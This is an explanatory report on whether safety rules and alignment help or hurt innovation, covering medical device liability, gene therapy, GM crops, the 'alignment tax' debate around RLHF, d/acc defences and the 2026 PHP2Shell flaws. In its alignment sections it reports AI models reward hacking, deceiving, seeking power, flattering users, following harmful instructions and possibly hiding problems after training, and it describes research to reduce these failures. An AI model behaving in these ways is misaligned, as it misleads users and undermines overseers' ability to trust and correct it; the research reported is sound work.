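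Moving devices from Class II to Class I lowered the prices of medical procedures that use them by 32% when an AI model was used to match devices to procedures. The estimated fall was less than half as large when human coders did the matching. Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61–71%, so removing a safety rule seems to have made the devices safer.

Rogers thinks the reason is legal liability. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, but they lost this defence when their devices moved to Class I. Large companies, which have the most to lose in a lawsuit, improved safety most. A later round of deregulation in 2015 affected devices that no longer had this protection, and Rogers finds no improvement in their safety. An approval system can evidently weaken a company's incentive to make its products safe if approval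 also protects it from liability.

Rogers also estimates that safety worsened when the FDA relaxed its rules early in a technology's life and improved when it did so late. The break-even point was about 30 years after introduction for devices moved out of Class III and about 63 years for those moved out of Class II.

### What lawsuits do to research

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that the threat of lawsuits usually encouraged research by American manufacturers. At the average level of liability in their sample, it raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. Companies redesigned their products to avoid being sued, and many of the new designs were worth selling. But where expected legal costs were very high, more liability reduced research, presumably because some companies gave up on products they could not afford to defend.

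Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found both effects in medicine. In 2017 they reported that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited the damages injured patients could win from doctors and hospitals. Doctors who expect to be sued will pay for safer equipment, so protecting them from lawsuits shrinks the market for it. The study is one of the few direct tests of the claim that accountability creates demand for safety technology.

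Their later study, published in 2022, looked at suppliers to implant makers. Around 1990, thousands of patients had faulty jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek, which went bankrupt. The patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly every case but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence, and it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers withdrew as well. Patents on implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents on other medical devices, although most of the implants affected by the suppliers' withdrawal were not faulty. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers.

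### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a working copy of his faulty gene, and he died four days later. In January 2000 the FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials. Its inspectors found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form also did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatments.

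The FDA first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death, so it seems possible that one accident set the field back ten years. Prompt reporting of side effects might have prevented the accident and would have cost almost nothing.

The death was only one cause of the delay. French doctors used gene therapy to treat children born without working immune systems, but from 2002 several of the children developed leukaemia, and the FDA suspended about 30 similar trials. The early viruses used to deliver genes were not good enough. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania research, went on to look for safer ones, and a virus from his laboratory now carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for infants with a deadly muscle-wasting disease. Some of the 18 years therefore went into making a product that doctors could responsibly sell. For a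 similar reason, Three Mile Island set nuclear power back much less than it appears from the dates alone.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, although nobody had shown that the approved ones had harmed anyone. Many Europeans had lost faith in food regulators in 1996, when British ministers admitted that beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease had probably given people a fatal brain disease, after insisting for years that it was safe. The failure to regulate beef properly therefore set back genetically modified crops.

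European lawmakers then tried the remedy that safety advocates recommend, passing rules in 2003 that required stricter approval, compulsory labels and the tracing of genetically modified ingredients from farm to shop. Approvals resumed in 2004, but supermarkets had already removed modified food from their own brands and saw no reason to bring it back. Farmers in the EU still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. When the EU let member states ban cultivation in 2015, more than half did so, although a European Commission review of 25 years of research had concluded in 2010 that modified crops were no riskier in themselves than conventional ones.

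These rules may have come too late, since trust is probably easier to keep than to rebuild. They also failed because shoppers had no reason to want the product. The first modified crops saved farmers money and work, but the food tasted the same, so a label only gave shoppers a reason to avoid it. In the United States, which regulated the crops more lightly and did not require labels for two decades, farmers now plant modified seed on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land.

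Chatbot users benefit directly, so a European-style collapse in demand is less likely for AI. The risk is greater when a company gains and the public sees only the hazard, for example if an insurer uses AI to process claims.

### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School made the most general version of the claim that rules help business. In a 1991 essay and a longer 1995 paper with Claas van der Linde, he argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better ways of working. A factory that has to emit less solvent may discover that it was wasting solvent. The savings could cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it.

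Critics replied that companies already look for ways to save money. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney (1995) thought Porter had collected success stories, and that the savings were tiny compared with what American industry spent on controlling pollution. Porter answered that managers have limited attention and overlook some savings. Freight brakes may be an example, if the railways did ignore equipment that would have repaid its cost within a few years.

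Economists now separate a weak version of the hypothesis, in which regulation causes innovation, from a strong one, in which the innovation leaves companies better off than they would have been without the rule. The weak version has held up fairly well. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries spent more on research after their pollution-control costs rose, but did not obtain more patents.

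The evidence for the strong version is weaker. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) compared American factories in counties that broke federal air quality limits, and so faced stricter rules, with factories elsewhere. Productivity was about 2.6% lower under the stricter rules, or 4.8% lower after their preferred correction for other influences. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb (2018) combined 103 studies and found that the most common result was no significant effect on competitiveness. Positive results were more common for whole countries than for individual companies, perhaps because one company's new method benefits others.

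The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that AI safety rules will lead to new safety methods, but it does not show that companies will profit. Cleaner air was still worth having in the counties where factories lost productivity, because it benefited residents' health, which is not counted in the factories' accounts.

### When rules enlarge a market

Safety rules are most likely to enlarge a market when buyers can't judge quality themselves, companies know in advance what they have to prove, and testing is quick compared with the life of the product. Slow or unpredictable approval tends to shrink a market, especially for small and new companies.

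AI only partly meets the condition about buyers. A trustworthy test would help a hospital choose a diagnostic tool, as in the lemons model. But tests of whether an AI model gives help with pathogens mainly protect people who aren't the customers, as brakes on freight trains do. Governments may therefore need to require these tests.

The comparison between medical devices and AI is weakest on standards. The FDA can tell a stent maker how many patients to follow, for how long, and which complications to count. Regulators can't yet give an AI company equivalent instructions about loss of human control, because experts haven't agreed on which results would show that a model is safe. The first companies to seek approval would probably bear the burden of the regulator's learning, as the pioneers in Stern's study did. Published guidelines would reduce that burden, and officials could write them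 sooner for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for loss of control.

AI also needs unusually quick testing. Even the extra seven months that Stern measured would leave customers with a model its developer had already surpassed. Small companies might run out of money while waiting.

Rogers's results favour letting companies release products freely and face lawsuits if something goes wrong, but only for technologies that have been in use for decades. They are therefore weak support for an accelerationist who wants AI companies treated this way. ChatGPT went on sale to businesses and the public only in 2023, and engineers are still discovering how such systems fail. The thresholds of 30 and 63 years come from medical devices and may not apply to software, which spreads and changes much faster. But the reasoning behind them still applies, because testing before release is most informative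 when nobody knows what can go wrong, though standards are also least clear at that stage.

Liability might fill some of the gap, because the largest AI companies have plenty of money to lose. The moderate liability that Viscusi and Moore found helpful would give these companies a reason to pay for safety research without waiting for an approval system. But a company that sells access to a general-purpose model is in much the same position as DuPont. It may earn a few cents when a start-up's medical tool uses the model, and face a lawsuit for millions if the tool harms a patient. If courts held the model's developer responsible for every such accident, it could forbid medical uses altogether, and careful start-ups would lose their supplier along with careless ones.

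## Does alignment research make AI more capable?

Some AI researchers argue that alignment makes models more capable, so a company that neglects it will end up with a worse product. The alignment tax would then be negative, meaning that a company would gain more than it lost by aligning its models. Michael Porter made a similar argument about pollution rules, which he thought could leave factories better off if they were well designed.

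AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, has promoted this claim in Washington. Rosenblatt (2025) tells policymakers in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that alignment is "on balance" not a drawback. His main example is a training method that researchers developed for alignment and that leading AI companies now use because they can't compete without it.

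### Capability before minus capability after

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards:

alignment tax = capability before − capability after.

In one experiment, researchers further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on examples of safe answers. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests rose from 57 to 97. Some of its scores on six general tests rose and others fell.

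| Test | What it measures | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 67.3 | 57.1 | 10.2 |
| AdvGLUE | Understanding text altered to mislead | 46.3 | 41.9 | 4.4 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 71.1 | 70.0 | 1.1 |
| HHH | Choosing helpful, honest and harmless answers | 86.6 | 87.9 | −1.3 |
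| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 22.9 | 24.6 | −1.7 |

Safety training lowered the model's average score across all six tests by 2.3 points, but the effect ranged from a large drop in instruction-following to a gain in science. The gain in science is doubtful because GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 25%.

The result also depends on the starting model. Meta had already trained this version of Llama to act as an assistant, so the experiment measures how much capability a finished product loses when more safety is added. A researcher could instead compare a raw model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant that companies sell. That comparison favors alignment much more, and the research that first made alignment look profitable used it.

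Reviewers of this research disagree even about how to define the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out a negative tax before anyone has measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that one must fall. The second approach is better because it leaves open whether the tax is positive or negative, which is the question in dispute.

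### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. It was hard to use because, when given an instruction, it might write more instructions of the same kind, which is how a web page containing the instruction might continue.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 in three steps:

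1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered thousands of new requests, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

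OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have relied only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

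InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step of training, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

People liked the model much better even though it had lost some measurable skills, so the alignment tax was strongly negative by the customers' standard but positive on a translation test. Customers' requests are probably the better guide to commercial value, since fewer than a fifth of them were for the kinds of classification and question-answering common in standard tests.

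InstructGPT is weaker evidence about safety. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but without that instruction it was no less toxic. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had become more reliable at following users' instructions, including harmful ones.

### Anthropic's "alignment bonus"

Anthropic also tested harmlessness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment measures did not reduce the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then applied RLHF to models of many sizes. Some contractors picked the more helpful of two answers, while others tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two.

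The small models did much worse on tests after alignment training. But the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on most tests when they received no worked examples, and about as well when they did. Models already trained to write code also became better at it. Bai and colleagues suspect that large models keep more of their earlier abilities when they are trained on something new.

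This is the best early evidence that alignment training can make models more capable (a negative "alignment tax"), but the models were trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the two goals often conflicted. A reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did equally badly at picking the helpful one. Training for helpfulness could therefore have produced the whole gain and masked a loss from training for harmlessness. Measuring any such loss would require comparing the capabilities of the combined model with those of a model trained only to be helpful. Anthropic did compare the two on safety, and the helpful-only model was far easier to provoke into harmful answers.

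### From "clean energy" to "military-grade engineering"

In 2024 AE Studio named the idea a "negative alignment tax". The company argued that the money to be made from more capable AI is too great for anyone to stop its development, so it is best to look for safety techniques that companies will have to adopt to compete. Its main example was RLHF.

Early in 2025 the company published two versions of an essay. The version for people already worried about AI compared alignment to clean energy, citing the fall in the price of solar panels from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 now. In the version for Washington, Rosenblatt used the F-16 instead. Military leaders thought the fighter's designers were naive to insist on a light, agile aircraft, but air forces around the world ended up buying it.

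The comparisons to solar power and the F-16 fit his policy proposals better than his claim that alignment isn't a cost. Solar power was expensive for decades, and governments paid for research and subsidised buyers until it became cheap. The American government also paid to develop the F-16. In both cases public money lowered a cost, so they would be good precedents for a technique that still has an alignment tax.

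Rosenblatt also lists ten research papers as evidence that safety measures improve performance. His summaries describe four of them as ways to get more correct answers in mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning. Only two summaries mention less harmful output. One of these is about Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects another model's answers. This is the kind of example he needs, because he reports gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

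*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives him less support. It reports a "pronounced" tax in a model with three billion parameters. As the model's answers scored higher on the reward model, it became worse at translation and reading comprehension. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF. This gave the best compromise of the methods they tried, but it usually meant giving up some alignment to recover the lost skills. Averaging only the lower layers of the network did improve both at once, compared with the model after RLHF. The paper is good evidence that engineers can reduce the tax, but not that they can bring it below zero.

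Another paper on the list, *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), has little to do with safety. It describes training models to criticise flawed solutions instead of imitating correct ones. An hour of training on 50,000 examples raised one model's average on six mathematics tests from 38% to 57%, compared with 50% for the best version trained by imitation. The main results cover mathematics, science and following instructions. Rosenblatt counts criticism as an "alignment-focused objective", but the same skill would help a model with harmful aims check its work.

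### Safetywashing

If researchers call any useful technique "alignment", alignment will always seem useful. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied the same problem in the tests that companies use to measure safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests and combined each model's scores into a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings were identical, and −100% means that they were reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

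| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
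| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score on one of these tests, such as TruthfulQA, as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they think researchers applying for safety grants also have a reason to do it.

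This weakens the early case for a negative alignment tax, because InstructGPT and Anthropic's models both improved on TruthfulQA. Treating that improvement as a gain in both safety and capability may be double counting.

The tests at the bottom of the table are a bigger problem for the claim. As models became more capable, they flattered users more and did better on a test of knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The second finding is nearly true by definition, since the test measures knowledge, but it still matters. A company can't count on reducing these dangers by improving its product in the usual way.

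However, a correlation across many models doesn't show what happens when someone changes one of them. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting how strongly alignment training affects a model. At a high setting, the TruthfulQA score of Qwen2.5 7B, a Chinese model, rose from 56 to 61, while its score in school mathematics fell from 82 to 66. With the same method, Llama's truthfulness score rose by seven points and its mathematics score fell by only two. A safety score that usually rises with capability can therefore rise while capability falls, and the same technique can reduce capability much more in one model than in another.

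### Reducing the tax

In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, safety training weakened at least some of a model's skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes one study of a model trained to reason step by step, in which the more effective safety training also reduced capability more.

Sun and colleagues think that part of the loss happens because safety training changes parameters that other skills depend on. In each step of training, an algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that most improves safety. Their method estimates which directions matter for general skills and removes the movement along them. Suppose a model had only two parameters, the best step for safety was (3, 4), and general skills depended only on the first parameter. The method would subtract (3, 0) and move the parameters by (0, 4). The model would still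 become safer, though by less in that step, and its general skills would hardly change.

They tried this on Llama with a longer, two-stage course of safety training. The average tax over the six general tests fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. The average of the four safety scores stayed at about 80, although the model became worse at handling harmful requests taken from real conversations and better at avoiding stereotypes. In a comparison of training times, the method took about 60% longer than ordinary safety training. A company may find the extra computing time easier to accept than the lost capability.

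Starting alignment earlier in training may also lower the alignment tax, the loss of capability that alignment can cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding artificial documents about AI to the text a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It points out, as Ouyang and colleagues did four years earlier, that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if this tax is low.

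These experiments used much smaller models than the ones companies now sell. If Anthropic's 2022 finding still holds, the alignment tax on frontier models is smaller than these experiments suggest. But that finding may not hold, because Anthropic measured the combined effect of helpfulness and harmlessness training, while most of the newer studies start from models that are already helpful.

### Automated alignment researchers

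In August 2026 a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme tested how far safety training can go without an obvious loss of capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do the research. Five agents at a time spent up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them on small open models. Another AI model checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model.

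The study reports how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model resisted 60% of attacks before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed (90 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60), or 75%, of the gap. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants. They closed 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. Models trained with these methods also beat the original models on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

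The agents had to preserve capability, but the check was fairly loose. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it lowered the model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions by enough that the margins of error before and after did not overlap. On a test of 500 questions, a fall from 70% to 63% would pass. The study therefore shows that any loss in those three skills was too small to fail this check. It doesn't show that the skills improved, and the methods may have damaged others that nobody tested.

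Even so, the results are encouraging, because a growth-based argument may hold as long as the tax is small. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs less than $1,000, plus the cost of training the models. At that price, a method would be worth using even if it only slightly lowered the chance of a costly accident.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for fixing seven of the failures. For three of them, no human idea both improved safety and passed the capability check, which suggests that it is easy to reduce capability by accident. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans could not.

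The agents also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, agents using a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72%. But all of this work depends on having a good test for the failure, and Chen and colleagues caution that it may not extend to alignment problems that are hard to measure. Loss of human control is likely to involve such problems.

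### Profitable safety needs no advocate

The objection to Berger and Oehlsen's spillover argument also applies to Rosenblatt's argument. If a technique makes a model both safer and more profitable, companies will adopt it on their own, as they did with RLHF, so requiring it by law or campaigning for it would change little.

For example, a safeguard might cost a company $10 million, bring it $4 million of extra business, and prevent an expected $20 million of harm to other people. Society would gain $14 million, but the company would lose $6 million, so it would probably refuse. If the safeguard brought in $12 million of business instead, the company would install it without public action. The case for public action therefore rests mainly on measures that lose companies money, such as pathogen filters, and evidence that other measures are profitable doesn't strengthen that case.

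Companies can overlook something profitable, as American railways may have done with freight brakes. There is also a good argument for funding research before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. A company that discovers a better training method can't easily keep it from competitors, and OpenAI published a paper describing InstructGPT. Governments and donors therefore have a reason to fund alignment research even if companies will eventually profit from it. Still, companies wanted usable chatbots badly enough that they might well have developed something like RLHF without any interest in safety.

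This reasoning strongly supports Rosenblatt's call for public funding of neglected research ideas, but it supports his other two proposals less well. He wants the government to offer grants, computing power or preferential contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods. If those methods already improve the product, taxpayers would be paying companies to do what they would have done anyway. He also wants to require computing centres on federal land to reserve part of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. Companies are most willing to fund that research themselves, and the condition would exclude work on safeguards that carry an alignment tax.

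The argument may still help reassure politicians who associate safety with delay. But it could make later requests for safety measures harder, because a legislator who has learned that alignment makes money might reasonably ask why a measure that loses money deserves support.

### Alignment that speeds up the danger

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think a negative alignment tax would be bad news, because alignment techniques that make AI more useful attract customers and investment, which bring dangerous systems closer. Their main example is also RLHF, which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 set off a race among AI companies. The critics also argue that RLHF teaches a model to avoid behaviour that people can recognise as bad, so it may hide problems without fixing them.

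AE Studio replies that companies will build more capable systems anyway, so it is better if the techniques they adopt also bring some safety. Many people in the field accept at least part of this argument. AE Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers, who generally disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities. But the statement was so broad that even a very cautious person could reject it.

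The dispute is partly about how much a technique reduces risk and how much it speeds up AI development. Suppose a technique lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points but brings powerful AI forward by a year, and that safety researchers would have used that year to lower the risk by two points themselves. The technique would then leave the risk unchanged, and a less effective one that sped up AI by as much would increase it. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that won't be solved just by making models more capable, which would reduce this danger.

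Optimists would count the same year as a benefit because cures and growth would arrive sooner. If the risk is unchanged, Bostrom's reasoning about people alive today would favour the technique, while someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe would see no gain in it. A negative alignment tax thus appeals most to people who already want AI to develop quickly, and some of the people most worried about safety would prefer techniques that make models safer without making them more capable.

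## Can building defences take the place of slowing down?

Defensive technology protects whatever somebody might attack with an AI model, such as computers, public health or people's ability to tell truth from lies, whereas alignment changes the model itself. Optimists like this approach because nobody has to stop building anything. It would also offer some protection if a criminal got hold of a model with no safeguards.

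### Differential technological development

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its academic name, "differential technological development", in 2002. He doubted that governments could ban a technology with large commercial potential, because someone would keep developing it, but thought they might influence the order in which technologies arrived. He advised holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

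Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he compares an imperfect ban to the lock on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but is still worth having. He also points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper named superintelligence as a technology to develop early because it could help defend against self-replicating nanobots, a common worry at the time. Few people would now call superintelligence a defensive technology, so whether a technology counts as defensive depends partly on which danger people have in mind.

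### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with accelerationists that even a ten-year delay to technology would do enormous harm. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit alone will produce the right inventions. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public support.

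The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin connects them through the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. One measure of the balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel out each dollar an attacker spends. At $3, small communities need a powerful protector, who may later oppress them, while at 30 cents they can protect themselves. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent while it gave most power to its provinces.

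Good defences also reduce the need for restrictions. If scientists can make a vaccine quickly, governments have less reason to force people to stay at home, and if computers are secure, the police have less reason to monitor the internet. This argument is based on growth, since people could keep more of a technology's benefits without accepting its dangers.

In the sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin considers what happens without each part of the programme. Acceleration without defence leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe. Defence without decentralisation gives power to a central authority that may itself be the danger, and he notes that government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid pandemic. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and lets whoever secretly keeps developing the technology get ahead.

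His examples cover four areas, and many of them are useful even when nobody is attacking.

| Area | Some of Buterin's examples | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet, solar panels, batteries | Power and communication in remote places |
| Biology | Air filters, rapid tests, vaccines that any modern hospital could make | Fewer colds and cases of flu |
| Cybersecurity | Secure chips in phones, browsers that keep programs away from private files | Safer payments and logins |
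| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets | Better forecasts and public debate |

Community Notes is a fact-checking feature on the social network X. It displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so no central authority has to decide what is true.

### How cleaner air slows an epidemic

Buterin's biology programme relies heavily on clean indoor air. Balvi, a fund he set up, has paid for air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States. It has also supported research on far-UVC lamps, which use a kind of ultraviolet light to disable germs in occupied rooms.

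Suppose that one infected pupil spends six hours in a classroom with 30 others who have no immunity. The pupil breathes out virus at a steady rate, and fresh air dilutes it. Researchers often estimate the risk with the Wells–Riley equation:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−qpt/Q).

Here q is the number of quanta of virus the pupil emits per hour, p is the air each person breathes per hour, t is the time in the room, and Q is the clean air supplied per hour. One quantum is a dose that infects about 63% of people.

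If the pupil emits 10 quanta an hour, each classmate breathes half a cubic metre an hour, and the room gets 400 cubic metres of clean air an hour, each classmate has a 7.2% chance of infection. On average, about 2.2 of them catch the disease. Adding two air purifiers that each clean 400 cubic metres an hour would triple the supply of clean air, reducing the chance of infection to 2.5% and the average number of new cases to 0.7.

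Across a whole population the effect is smaller, because people also infect one another outdoors, at close range and in buildings without filters. Suppose each case of a new disease leads to 2.4 more, that 60% of infections happen through the air in buildings that could have filters, and that filters prevent two thirds of those. Each case then leads to

2.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 1.44 more.

With filters, the epidemic still grows, but much more slowly. In the tenth round of infection, a single initial case would lead to about 38 new cases, compared with about 6,300 without filters. The slower growth gives scientists time to make a vaccine. To stop the epidemic, other measures would need to prevent just under a third of the remaining infections. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, filters work alongside pocket air testers, and the disease dies out after 60% of people wear a mask when the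 tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

The percentages in this example are illustrative, and filters alone could not contain a disease as contagious as measles. But a filter removes airborne particles even if no one has identified the pathogen in them. A vaccine can't protect anyone until scientists know what to vaccinate against, so filters are particularly useful against a new disease that someone designed with AI.

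### Who pays for defences

Berger and Oehlsen's point about underinvestment applies to air filters, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the company that pays for them. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen complains that Buterin never specifies how to change the market so that safety becomes more profitable. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times as much profit.

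Jason Crawford's "solutionism" has the same gap. In a 2021 essay, he argued that people should set about solving the problems that technology creates, rather than deny them or despair of them. One of his models is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of fertiliser and urged chemists to make it from the nitrogen in the air. They succeeded within about 15 years. But farmers were eager to buy fertiliser, whereas few people will pay to prevent a pandemic that may never come. Germany also used the same chemistry to make explosives in the First World War.

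Some investors are betting that start-ups can sell defensive technology. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, launched "def/acc", a programme for defensive start-ups. In 2025 the AI security company Irregular raised $80 million. Two companies developing defences against biological threats, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, raised $30 million and $15 million, with OpenAI among their backers. These companies can sell to AI developers, drug companies or governments, but protection that benefits everybody is much harder for a start-up to sell.

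Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed that governments use prizes and purchase guarantees to create the missing demand. A prize can work quickly when success is easy to check. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The winning team received $4 million. Maintaining an invention after it wins a prize still requires separate funding.

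With a purchase guarantee, a government promises to buy a product if it works. Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop, has an even chance of working and would earn $200 million from ordinary sales. A company can expect to earn only $100 million, so it won't start. If the government guarantees another $500 million for a vaccine that works, the expected earnings rise to $350 million and the project is worthwhile. If the vaccine fails, the government pays nothing. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. The buyer must be able to define success in advance, which is much easier for a vaccine than for keeping AI under human control.

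Buterin prefers ways of giving that don't put one government or foundation in charge. Under "quadratic funding", a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people each give $1, the project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, with $9,900 of it from a central pool. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the pool adds nothing. The formula favours broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest and neglect widely used software that gets little attention. He has since proposed asking jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and using AI models to extend their answers to thousands of other projects.

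The largest promise so far came from the OpenAI Foundation, which in October 2025 committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for technical protection against AI's risks. It did not say how it would divide the money. In March 2026 it expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year, so most of the $25 billion had been pledged but not spent.

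### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Computer security has since provided a real-world test. PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in.

One of the flaws had been under discussion for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, while repairing a problem that an outside audit had found. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, the software could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit this. The security team designed several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating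 new weaknesses. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on which fix to use. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

AI-assisted research turned this theoretical problem into an urgent one. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit as part of an OpenAI programme, and 12 days later one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The fix took another 71 days, and staff eventually worked weekends and around the clock. Meanwhile, the largest web hosts received the fixes in secret. Details leaked on 20 October, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that some organisations shut down their websites as a precaution.

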